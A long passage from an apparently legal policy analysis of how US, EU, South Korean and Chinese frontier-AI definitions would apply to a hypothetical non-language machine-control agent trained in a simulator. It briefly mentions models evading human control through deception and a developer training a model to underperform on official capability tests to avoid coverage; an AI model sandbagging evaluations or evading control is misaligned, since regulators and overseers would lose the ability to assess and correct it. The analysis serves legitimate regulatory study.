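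The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a similar definition with the same figures for compute and cost. It also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model if that training cost more than $5 million. At the same chip price, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If the developer had trained a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the agent on small cranes, that model could have counted as a frontier model with less than a twenty-fifth of the compute otherwise required.

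The 2025 text defined AI as a system that uses "machine- and human-based inputs" to perceive its environment. The developer's one argument would have been that the agent fell outside this definition because it learned entirely from a simulator. A court would have been unlikely to accept this weak argument, because the port's staff would at least have had to tell the agent which ship to unload, and the objectives it learned to pursue were human ones.

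The 2025 text would also have made it easier to cover the neurosymbolic system made of 2,000 networks. It defined an AI model as an information system "or component of an information system", so the Attorney General could have treated the whole product as the model. The Attorney General would still have had to persuade a court to add up the costs of 2,000 training runs, which would have been harder because the text measured cost over "the final training run", in the singular.

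### How New York added the foundation-model condition

The condition came from a compromise over the whole law. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, that changes the first. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to either replace the entire text with California's law or veto the bill. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text but kept some of New York's provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

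In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill would have put "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her complaint was probably that the duties were vague, though it might have been that the definition covered too many kinds of model.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) then repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition of a frontier model, including the three conditions for a foundation model.

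Commentators described the change in detail without mentioning this effect. Cooley noted that the amendment removed the cost test and the rule on distilled models. MultiState also noted the removal of the distilled-model rule, and concluded that both versions cover the most advanced developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* attributed the narrower scope to the new revenue threshold. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2025), written before the amendment, called the two definitions similar in scope. It discussed compute and money but not the foundation-model condition. The point wasn't a prominent part of the debate, though someone may well have raised it elsewhere.

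The models anyone expected to pass 10^26 operations were built on language models, which easily meet the three conditions, so the two definitions are much the same for them. The definitions differ only for a system like the agent, for which the answer was certain before the amendment and only probable after it.

If the agent's developer is a start-up, the other changes matter even more than the definition. The 2025 text classified developers as large by how much they had spent on training, so a company with no sales but a $690 million training run would have had every duty in the act. These duties included a ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amended act has no such ban. Under its revenue test, the start-up would have only the lighter reporting duties, and only if its agent is a foundation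 model.

SB 1047's findings listed advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science as possible benefits of "generative artificial intelligence". New York's 2026 findings contain almost the same sentence, but with "foundation models" in place of generative AI. This change helps the case that systems other than language models are covered, because legislators who expected foundation models to help forecast wildfires were presumably not thinking only of chatbots.

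### The two definitions in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used both approaches. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by description and set an interim rule for which developers had to report to the government. The LawAI paper quotes both provisions.

The description covered only models that were trained on broad data, contained "at least tens of billions of parameters" and applied across a wide range of contexts. A model also had to "generally" use self-supervision and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health and safety. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

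The agent might not meet this description, depending on what "generally" means in "generally uses self-supervision". If it means that such models usually do, the agent could be an exception and still be covered. If it means that most of a particular model's training must be self-supervised, the agent is excluded, since none of its training was. The dangerous-ability condition is less of an obstacle, because the abilities listed after "such as" are only examples, and a system that can drive lorries and run a port could threaten public safety without writing code. The parameter count would exclude a brain-like system that was small but very capable.

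The interim rule was much simpler. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. It would have covered the agent and the largest version of the protein model ESM3, which was trained with roughly ten times the biological threshold. Biden's officials could cover ESM3 without deciding whether designing proteins is one task or many, because they had set a lower threshold for the kind of data that worried them.

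The Commerce Department's attempt to replace the interim rule made it less clear whether the agent was covered. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), the department proposed quarterly reports on "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. But in the proposal, as published on govinfo, the department repeated the order's description and explained that the reporting duty was meant for dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions. The agent's developer could have relied on that stated intent to argue against reporting, and the department could have relied on the word "any" to require it. The proposal left out biological models because the department planned to cover them in a separate survey, as Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes. President Trump revoked the order on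 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

### Definitions based on what a model can do

A compute threshold misses any system that becomes dangerous on less compute. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. To catch models below that threshold, it also covered those that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The Assembly later removed this performance test, after objections that the bill would stifle innovation.

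The agent was already above the threshold, so it didn't need the bill's alternative test, which was based on performance. A brain-like learner that got similar abilities from a thousandth of the compute would have needed that test, and might not have qualified. The LawAI paper notes that the bill judged performance by the usual benchmarks for the leading foundation models. In 2024 those were mostly exam questions and programming problems, which a system without language can't answer. So although the California Senate's test didn't formally exclude any design, in practice it worked only for systems that could read. The European Commission's AI Office had the same difficulty a year later, when its draft guidelines judged a speech-only model by whether it could do roughly what text models do.

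President Trump's own order avoids that difficulty by testing a single ability. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their skill at cyber operations. The order has no compute threshold and no condition about generality, language or training method. An agent that had learned to break into computers purely by practising on simulated networks could be covered. The port agent probably wouldn't be, because it never learned to hack and the tests don't measure the damage it could do with a crane.

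Being covered under this order also has very little effect for now. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if officials write the criteria narrowly. Because the tests are classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

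The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence by ability. It describes AI that can work autonomously for long periods on broad objectives, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. An AI must have all of these characteristics or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition doesn't depend on language or on how the system learned. An agent that can't read a contract or follow a conversation still wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't match people at most of these tasks.

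However, developers' duties under the bill depend on a separate definition. Developers would have to put any "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, through a federal testing programme before deploying it. The system doesn't have to be a foundation model, so the agent would be covered. The senators described the systems they feared by ability but based the testing requirement on compute. This is sensible because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody can show that a system is superintelligent until it exists.

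Other federal proposals could make the state definitions irrelevant. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described compulsory testing as something Congress might consider. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) presented a House bill, H.R. 9925, as a possible first comprehensive federal framework. The House draft that Roll Call covered in June would preempt state laws for three years, and the Senate draft that Stan described in September would preempt them and impose a duty of care on AI companies. If Congress passed a preemptive law with its own criteria for coverage, a system that didn't meet them could have no frontier duties anywhere in the United States, even if California's definition would have covered it.

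### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and is closer to SB 1047 than to the current American laws. Article 32 puts safety duties on companies whose AI systems pass a threshold of cumulative training compute that the government sets by decree. The decree that took effect with the act set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations and added conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

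The agent would probably be covered under the Korean conditions, because it is far above the compute threshold, is clearly not old technology, and could kill someone by making a mistake with a crane. Like California's foundation-model test, these conditions give a regulator grounds to exclude a large but harmless model, but they consider risk instead of versatility. Risk is easier to argue about when a system has an unfamiliar design, because a court can see what a runaway lorry does without deciding whether driving and port management are distinct tasks.

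The act also refers to AI *systems*, not models, so the 2,000 networks with a reasoning engine fit it more easily. They fail the European definition mainly because no single network is general, which wouldn't matter under the Korean act. A spiking chip that does only integer arithmetic would be as hard to classify under Korean law as under European law, because the Korean decree counts floating-point operations. Fines under the act go up to only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

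China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, have no compute threshold. They apply to models that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video, when a company uses them to offer a service to the public in mainland China. The agent would fall outside these rules on both counts, because its steering commands are hardly content in this sense and its customers are ports and factories rather than the public. A much smaller video generator, offered to the public there in a phone app, would be covered from launch.

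The Chinese definition resembles the European Commission's working test, since both depend on whether a model produces words or pictures, but it fits its purpose better. The Chinese rules largely govern what the public sees and reads, so there is little to regulate in a system that produces nothing to see or read. The EU's duties for the most capable models concern what those models could do, including how far they might escape control, and the form of a model's output is a poor guide to that.

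### What it would cost to drop the condition

The main objection to a definition based on compute alone is that it would cover large specialised models. A weather or drug-discovery model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been a covered model under SB 1047 and a frontier model under New York's 2025 text, if its training cost enough.

So far, this problem is hypothetical, because ESM3 and the weather model Aurora are both far below the threshold. The objection will become more serious as computing gets cheaper, but by then regulators will also have many more general models to deal with. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 operations by 2030. Twenty large weather and chemistry models would add less than a tenth to that total.

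The burden on each of those twenty would depend on the duties imposed. SB 1047 would have been a real burden for a weather company because it required a way to shut the model down completely, a yearly audit by an outside firm and a compliance statement signed by a senior officer. The company would also have had to consider whether switching off its forecasts would disrupt critical infrastructure, and doing so could easily disrupt an airport or a power grid. The current state laws mostly require disclosure, although New York also charges large developers a share of the regulator's running costs, which would be hard to justify to a weather forecaster.

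New York's legislators made the duties lighter, so covering a harmless model by mistake would burden its developer less, yet the same bill narrowed the range of models covered. The best argument for the narrower definition is uniformity with California's law. Companies can now use much the same paperwork in both states, and a different definition would have reduced that benefit. But it would have affected only unusual systems, and their developers could have coped with the difference.

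Covering a drug-discovery model isn't obviously a mistake. The committee studying SB 53 worried about, among other dangers, a drug-design system that could propose chemical weapons. It would be reasonable for a safety regulator to know about a model trained with a hundred times the compute of ESM3, even if the model could do nothing outside chemistry. Stronger examples of pointless coverage are weather models and game-playing agents, such as a successor to AlphaGo Zero that was trained with 10^26 operations but could still only play Go.

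According to the LawAI paper, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a law that relies on compute alone can drift from its purpose. The foundation-model condition is meant to correct this, but generality is also only a rough proxy for risk, and it is much harder to measure than compute.

At a threshold of 10^26 operations, with duties that are mostly about disclosure, requiring a model to be general does more harm than good. It spares a few rich companies some paperwork but leaves room for a legal dispute over the systems regulators understand least. This argument against the requirement fails at the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. The Commission's own examples of narrow models, which include a speech transcriber, a chess program and a weather model, each used ten times that much compute. Without a test of generality, all of them would be general-purpose models,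 along with many others from small companies and research groups.

### The simulated agent under each text

The last column assumes a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. "Arguable" again means that there would be a serious case both for and against coverage.

| Text | Status | What decides coverage | Simulated agent | Very large weather model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
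| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Replaced before the veto | Compute, or equivalent performance | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in 2024 | Compute and cost | Covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Replaced in March 2026 | Compute and cost, or distillation | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Law; New York's applies from January 2027 | Foundation model, then compute | Probably covered | Outside |
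| Executive Order 14110, description | Revoked in 2025 | Data, training method, size, range and dangerous abilities | Arguable | Outside |
| Executive Order 14110, interim rule | Revoked in 2025 | Compute, with a lower figure for biology | Covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Skill at cyber operations | Outside, unless it can hack | Outside |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill introduced in 2025 | Compute | Covered | Covered |
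| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Compute, how advanced the system is, and risk | Probably covered | Arguable |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Generating content for the public | Outside | Outside |

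## How regulators can extend the definitions

Regulators can change some parts of these definitions without a new law, but those parts are mostly numerical thresholds, and the simulated agent already exceeds all of them. Whether the definitions cover it depends on phrases such as "significant generality" and "broad data set". The European Commission and New York's new AI office, DIGIT, can interpret those phrases within limits. California's Legislature did not expressly give any agency that power.

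| Part of the law | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| EU: the Commission's language test and its 10^23 figure | Commission | New guidelines |
| EU: the 10^25 presumption | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Delegated act |
| EU: the tier of a particular general-purpose model | Commission | Designation under Annex XIII |
| EU: Article 3(63) | Parliament and the Council | New legislation, proposed by the Commission |
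| California: all definitions | Legislature | New statute |
| New York: how to read an unclear phrase | DIGIT | Rule, which courts can review |
| New York: the wording of the definitions | Legislature | New statute |

### Revising the Commission's guidelines

The Commission could remove most of the agent's advantage by publishing new guidelines, which neither Parliament nor the Council has to approve. The July 2025 version (European Commission, 2025) has a section on review and updates, and the law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), expects the Guidelines to evolve as the technology and its uses change. The Commission can also work quickly. In 2025 it took only three months to go from a consultation draft to a final text with a compute figure ten times higher.

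It might be enough for the Commission to publish one example of a model that controls many kinds of machinery and produces no language, but still counts as general-purpose because its tasks are so varied. The agent's developer would then find it hard to argue that its own model was presumed to be outside the definition.

The Commission could go further and add the control of machines to the list of outputs in its test. The agent would then be presumed to be a general-purpose model, but so would every robot-arm controller and game-playing program above 10^23 FLOP. Their developers could rely on the exception for narrow models, as the developer of a speech transcriber can now, but many small robotics companies would have to show that their models qualify. The worked example would achieve nearly as much with much less paperwork.

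The benchmarks the Commission may consider in future would help with the agent only if they tested what a model can do with unfamiliar machines or software.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that "significant generality" is still undefined, and suggests that the vagueness is probably deliberate, to leave room for rapid developments. If so, it helps the Commission, which can apply the phrase to an unfamiliar design without an amendment. Companies, however, have to guess whether the phrase covers their models.

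The Commission can't broaden the definition in Article 3(63) by publishing new guidelines. The 2,000 small networks with a reasoning engine would probably still fall outside it, because none of the networks is general on its own.

### Thresholds and designation in the EU's upper tier

The Commission has stronger powers over the upper tier. Under Article 51(3), it must amend the thresholds by delegated act when that is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Legislators can empower the Commission to use delegated acts to change or supplement the less essential parts of a law. The Commission first consults national experts. Parliament or the Council can then block the act within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

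The Commission could use this power to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold. Article 51 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify a change. Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so ordinary models pass 10^25, which is a reason to raise it. A higher threshold would make it easier for an unusual system with modest compute to avoid the presumption.

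The same paragraph lets the Commission "supplement benchmarks and indicators". The Commission can't use a delegated act to rewrite the definition of a floating-point operation in Article 3(67), but it could add an indicator for brain-like systems based on the operations a spiking chip performs.

The Commission can also place a single model in the upper tier by designating it. Annex XIII sets out seven criteria:

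- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output
- the results of benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks
- its reach among businesses
- its number of registered end users

The criterion on inputs and outputs suits non-language systems fairly well because it directs the Commission to the state of the art for each modality. Officials could therefore compare a machine-control agent with other machine-control systems instead of with chatbots. The agent would also rate highly on the criteria of autonomy and adaptability.

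But the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, so designation would make no difference to the agent. If the agent is a general-purpose model, its compute already puts it in the upper tier by presumption. Otherwise, the Commission can't designate it, however dangerous it is. Designation matters much more for a general system with little countable compute, such as one trained on an analogue chip. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

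The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It is unclear whether, by early December, the panel had issued an alert or the Commission had designated any model. The 10^25 figure appears unchanged.

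None of these powers extends to Article 3(63), which Parliament and the Council can amend only through ordinary legislation proposed by the Commission. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is fast for the EU. An amendment would hardly be worthwhile for the agent, because the definition already fits it and the main obstacle is the Commission's own test.

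### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department can only make recommendations, which the Legislature can ignore. The provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, lists "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as the terms to review, but omits "foundation model", which the agent's status depends on.

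The omission is made worse by the review's stated aim, which is to keep the definition of "frontier model" up to date so that it applies to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The aim therefore includes the condition that might exclude the agent, that a frontier model must be a foundation model. The department could try to avoid this by recommending that the definition begin with "an artificial intelligence model" instead of "a foundation model". That would technically be advice about a listed term, but it would be hard to reconcile with the aim.

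The factors that the department must weigh favour such a change. It should look for definitions that let developers find out early whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on all three, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins and an outsider can make a rough estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. The criterion "trained on a broad data set" does badly on all three, especially for an agent whose experience depends on its own actions. An official who applied these factors consistently would have good reason to question the foundation-model test, even though the Legislature didn't ask for that.

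The department must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal policy, and must align with a definition in federal law or regulation as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted a definition limited to language models, the department could refuse to follow it on the ground that it would exclude other frontier systems.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026. The form has a field for each of the three listed terms and another for optional input, so anyone worried about "foundation model" could have raised it there. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports, lists the January deadline but no filed report. It is unclear whether the department has circulated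 a draft.

Even a helpful recommendation would take time to have any effect. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect on 1 January 2028. The Legislature can make an urgent bill effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

The review replaced a stronger power in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have let the Attorney General issue regulations adjusting the definition of a developer subject to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power, in its September 2025 analysis, among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Replacing regulations with advice makes it harder for the law to do what Governor Newsom called for when he vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. In his veto message, which the committee quotes in another analysis, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with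 the technology itself".

The lost power might not have brought the agent under the bill, though. It concerned which *developers* the bill covered, so the Attorney General would have struggled to use it to rewrite the definition of a foundation model. A power to change the revenue threshold, for example, would not have settled whether simulated experience is a data set.

### How far a New York rule could go

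New York's legislators gave DIGIT more discretion. Section 1429 of the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate text) lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad, and notes that the Department of Financial Services, which includes DIGIT, has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The department may want a similar role in AI.

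DIGIT would normally have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days. A company could then challenge the final rule in court. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. DIGIT can therefore explain the foundation-model test but can't replace it.

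A rule stating that a "data set" includes records a model generates and learns from during training would probably survive a legal challenge, because it would settle a real ambiguity in a technical phrase and leave the other conditions in place. DIGIT could also explain that "broad" refers to the variety of subjects or activities in the data, regardless of how many programs produced it. Together, the two rules would remove nearly all doubt about whether the definition covers the agent.

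A rule that treated every model above 10^26 operations as a foundation model would probably fail. It would cover a weather model that plainly isn't adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and it would restore much of the definition that legislators repealed in March 2026.

As a middle option, DIGIT might presume that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a foundation model unless its developer shows that it is narrow. This would be sensible, but a court could object that the legislature put no such burden on developers. The rule on data sets would be safer and would achieve nearly as much.

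*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the LawAI paper, describes a comparable case from federal law, a dispute over the term "small electric motor". Congress had defined the term loosely, and in 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule interpreting it to cover motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. A court upheld the rule in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable.

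That argument is weaker in federal courts now. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so a judge would decide which reading of "small electric motor" was better. An agency has a stronger case if legislators expressly told it to define the term. *Loper Bright* doesn't bind New York courts reviewing a state agency under state law, but the weakness that the paper identifies also exists in New York, because Section 1429 grants a general power to implement the act and doesn't mention definitions.

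The same section lets DIGIT consider extra reporting requirements, but section 1425 limits the whole article to frontier models, so DIGIT couldn't use those requirements to get information about the agent from a developer that has no frontier model. It could get slightly more information through the disclosure statements that large frontier developers have to file, because it decides what they contain. It might ask each company to list any model above 10^26 operations that the company considers outside the definition. A company that makes both a large language model and a general agent would then have to mention the agent, but the start-up that makes only the agent would still file nothing.

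DIGIT can also recommend amendments to any part of the article, including the foundation-model definition, in annual reports that begin on 1 January 2028. Its remit is wider than the California department's but starts a year later. A detailed rule before then seems unlikely. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed only in September. A small staff that also has to handle registrations and incident reports will probably not start by writing rules for a system that nobody has built.

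### Testing ability, risk or novelty

Lawmakers could also define a model by what it can do, which is the most direct kind of definition. The LawAI paper explains that such a definition does not use compute as a stand-in for ability, so it should last longer as algorithms improve. Lawmakers could specify exact tests, which an agency would need to update often, or describe the abilities in general terms and leave others to judge which models have them.

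A general description such as "able to learn and carry out tasks in several unrelated fields with little supervision" could easily cover the agent. Exact tests, such as the performance test in SB 1047, would cover it only if someone had designed them for systems that act instead of answering questions.

A model's abilities are also much harder to measure than its training compute, and a developer generally can't measure them until training is over. By then the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing whether the law covered the model. A developer that wanted to avoid coverage could test its model without much effort, or train it to do badly on the official tests without reducing its actual abilities. Regulators could reduce this risk by running their own tests, but they would need access to the model before they knew whether the law covered it.

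Compute is harder to manipulate, according to the paper. This is true of most language models but less so of self-play agents, because in the EU a developer might avoid counting much of the compute by publishing the agent's practice games. Publishing the games would at least not affect a capability test.

Regulators could include risk directly in a definition. This would let them exclude a very capable model that was demonstrably harmless, and it would suit a machine-control agent, whose possible accidents are easy to imagine. But according to the paper, risk is even harder to measure than ability. The developer would also be the main source of evidence about a new design's risks, and would have a strong incentive to conclude that they are small.

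The paper's most interesting option for non-language systems is an "epistemic element", a test of how well regulators understand a model. The paper compares this to American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances and treats anything not on the list as new. A company must notify the agency before manufacturing a new substance, even if the substance later turns out to be safe.

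A similar rule for AI would cover the agent because nobody had seen anything like it. The Commission takes almost the opposite approach, treating an unfamiliar kind of output as a reason to presume that a model falls outside the rules. A very large weather model might also be covered at first, but only until regulators had learned enough about it. Deciding what counts as new would be difficult because every training run produces a slightly different model, whereas a chemical has a fixed structure that a company can look up. Legislators would have to either assign a regulator to classify models or use a rough sign of novelty, such as a training method or modality that no registered model had used at that scale.

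### Several triggers or several conditions

The state definitions set several conditions, and a model that fails any one of them is not covered. Lawmakers could instead cover any model that meets at least one condition on a list. The EU's upper tier of general-purpose models already works this way, since a model can qualify through either compute or designation.

Such a list would cover the agent if one trigger were 10^26 operations with no further condition. A second trigger based on ability could cover a brain-like learner that used very little compute, and a third based on the number of users could cover robots that became general in their owners' homes. The LawAI paper argues that the number of users indicates too little about risk to be a definition by itself, but accepts it as a useful addition. It also describes partly redundant measures as useful, because one can work where another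 fails.

Each added trigger would bring in some harmless systems, and a company would have to check every trigger before concluding that it had no duties, so a short list is better than a long one. A trigger set at 10^26 operations would add little burden. A trigger based on the number of users could affect many more companies and would need a fairly high threshold.

### Regulating the developer

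A law could also apply to companies that spend heavily on AI, whatever kind of model they build. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, House Bill 4668, that has no compute threshold. It would cover companies that have spent at least $100 million over the past year and have put at least $5 million into one model.

The agent's developer would pass both spending tests with its $690 million training run. The company would therefore be covered if "model" in the bill means any AI model, but if the bill limits the word to foundation models, coverage would again depend on arguments about data sets and generality.

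This approach could miss the 2,000 networks. At the same hourly chip price, each network would cost only about $110,000 to train, and all of them together about $220 million. The company would easily meet the yearly test, but none of its models would reach the $5 million threshold unless a court counted the whole system as one model. A low-power learner like the one Oak Lab hopes to build might never cost that much to train either.

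A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing the work among subsidiaries. Lawmakers can prevent this by adding up the spending of affiliated companies, as California and New York already do for revenue. Keeping the threshold meaningful as prices fall is harder, and outsiders can't easily check a private company's spending. But a company usually knows its budget before it knows how capable its model will be, so a spending threshold gives developers early notice that the law may cover them.

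Reason Foundation warns that compliance will become more complicated if five or ten more states write their own definitions, and would prefer them all to follow the same national or international standards. This is a fair objection to each state adopting a different improvement, but it doesn't show that the shared definition should be California's. A gap copied into other states' laws would be more serious than a gap in one state's law.

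### A broad statute with details from an agency

In the last approach, legislators write a broad definition and expressly authorise an agency to fill in the details. The LawAI paper describes this as a way to combine the legitimacy of a statute with the expertise and speed of an agency. Still, making a federal rule in the United States can take several months to several years, and White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause. In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait before new restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China took effect.

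What the agency is allowed to change matters a great deal. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, according to the paper, ineffective at best.

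An agency that can only update a compute figure could end up in the same position with AI. It could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, but that wouldn't help with a model that learned on an analogue chip or a developer who denied having a data set. The paper warns that after *Loper Bright*, such a narrow authorisation might not let a federal agency consider factors other than compute, even after a technical breakthrough.

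A very broad authorisation would let unelected officials decide which companies to regulate, and it could exceed constitutional limits on how much power Congress can delegate. Congress currently only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing to do so just twice, both in 1935. But some justices want a stricter rule, and the Court has become more sceptical when an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance. In the EU, legislators must similarly settle the essential elements of a law themselves, so they could hardly leave the whole definition of a general-purpose AI model to a delegated act.

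The American laws would be better designed if they covered every model above 10^26 operations and authorised an agency to exempt models that it finds to be narrow. The agent would be covered from the start, and a weather company could apply for an exemption. Developers could predict their status from a number they already track. The agency would be using an express power to reduce duties, which is less likely to provoke a lawsuit than a rule that adds them. If the agency were slow, a few weather companies would have to publish unnecessary reports, whereas under the present definitions a slow agency leaves the agent's developer to decide for itself whether to report anything.

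## What coverage would require of a non-language system

If regulators decided that the simulated agent was a covered model, its developer would have to work out what each duty meant for a product that operates cranes and can't produce text. Some duties, such as the EU's copyright rules, would have little to apply to. The duties on catastrophic risk fit the agent much better, but in California and New York most of them apply only to companies with large revenues.

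### When the duties begin

In the EU, most duties begin when a company places its model on the market. In its Guidelines, the European Commission interprets this as supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Copying the model onto a customer's own computers counts, and a port would probably run the agent on its own computers. The exclusion for research and prototyping ends once the model is placed on the market.

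The upper tier has an earlier deadline. The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's compute before the main training run begins and, if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, to notify the Commission within two weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the research exclusion, because the model has not yet been trained at that stage. The most sensible reading is that a company must give this early notice if it intends to sell the model in the EU.

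Using the agent only in-house wouldn't necessarily avoid the EU duties, because the Commission treats internal use that is essential to a service for third parties as placing on the market. For example, if the developer ran a container terminal in Rotterdam that couldn't unload ships without the agent, the agent would count as placed on the market, because unloading ships is a service to shipping companies.

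California and New York require a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model. California defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company running a terminal in Los Angeles with its own agent wouldn't be deploying it. Lending the agent to a port mainly for evaluation wouldn't count as deployment either. The duty to report critical safety incidents isn't limited to deployed models, so the company would have to report a qualifying accident in both cases. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

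### A start-up without revenue

Suppose the agent's developer has raised $2 billion, spent $690 million of it on the training run and sold nothing. It is below the $500 million revenue threshold for the states' main duties, and even if its first-year sales exceeded that amount, it wouldn't become a large frontier developer until the following January. The EU has no revenue threshold.

The table shows the start-up's duties if all three laws cover the agent and it belongs in the EU's upper tier.

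| Duty | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator about the model | Yes | No | No |
| Publish information at release | Summary of training content | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Write technical documentation | Yes | No | No |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | No | No |
| Test the model and assess its risks | Yes | No | No |
| Protect the model against theft | Yes | No | No |
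| Report serious incidents | Yes | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk | No specific rule | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who raise concerns | Under general EU whistleblower law | Yes | Not in the RAISE Act |
| Maximum fine under the AI law itself | €15 million | None | None |

Neither state would require the start-up to check whether the agent could cause a catastrophe before selling it. The company would have to be honest in any public claims about that risk, but it could choose to make none. California's whistleblower chapter protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a small company might not employ anyone in that role.

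The penalty sections of both California's SB 53 and New York's statute name only large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face fines under them. Some law firms' summaries could suggest otherwise. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) refers to penalties for violating "a frontier developer's obligations", and Davis Wright Tremaine lists New York's penalties among the provisions for all frontier developers. California's Attorney General might still sue the start-up under the state's unfair-competition law for breaching SB 53. An employee who suffered retaliation could also sue and recover legal fees.

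If simulated experience counts as a data set, this company would therefore have to publish a short web page, report serious accidents and leave its safety staff free to speak. A developer with Google's revenue would need a full safety framework. Otherwise, neither developer would have these duties.

### Languages, training data and copyright

The states' transparency reports are easy to adapt. Every frontier developer has to give its website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages (for the agent, none), output modalities, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The intended uses would be the hardest to describe, because the agent learns unfamiliar machines so quickly. "Operating industrial and transport machinery" would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the agent could also run a chemical plant.

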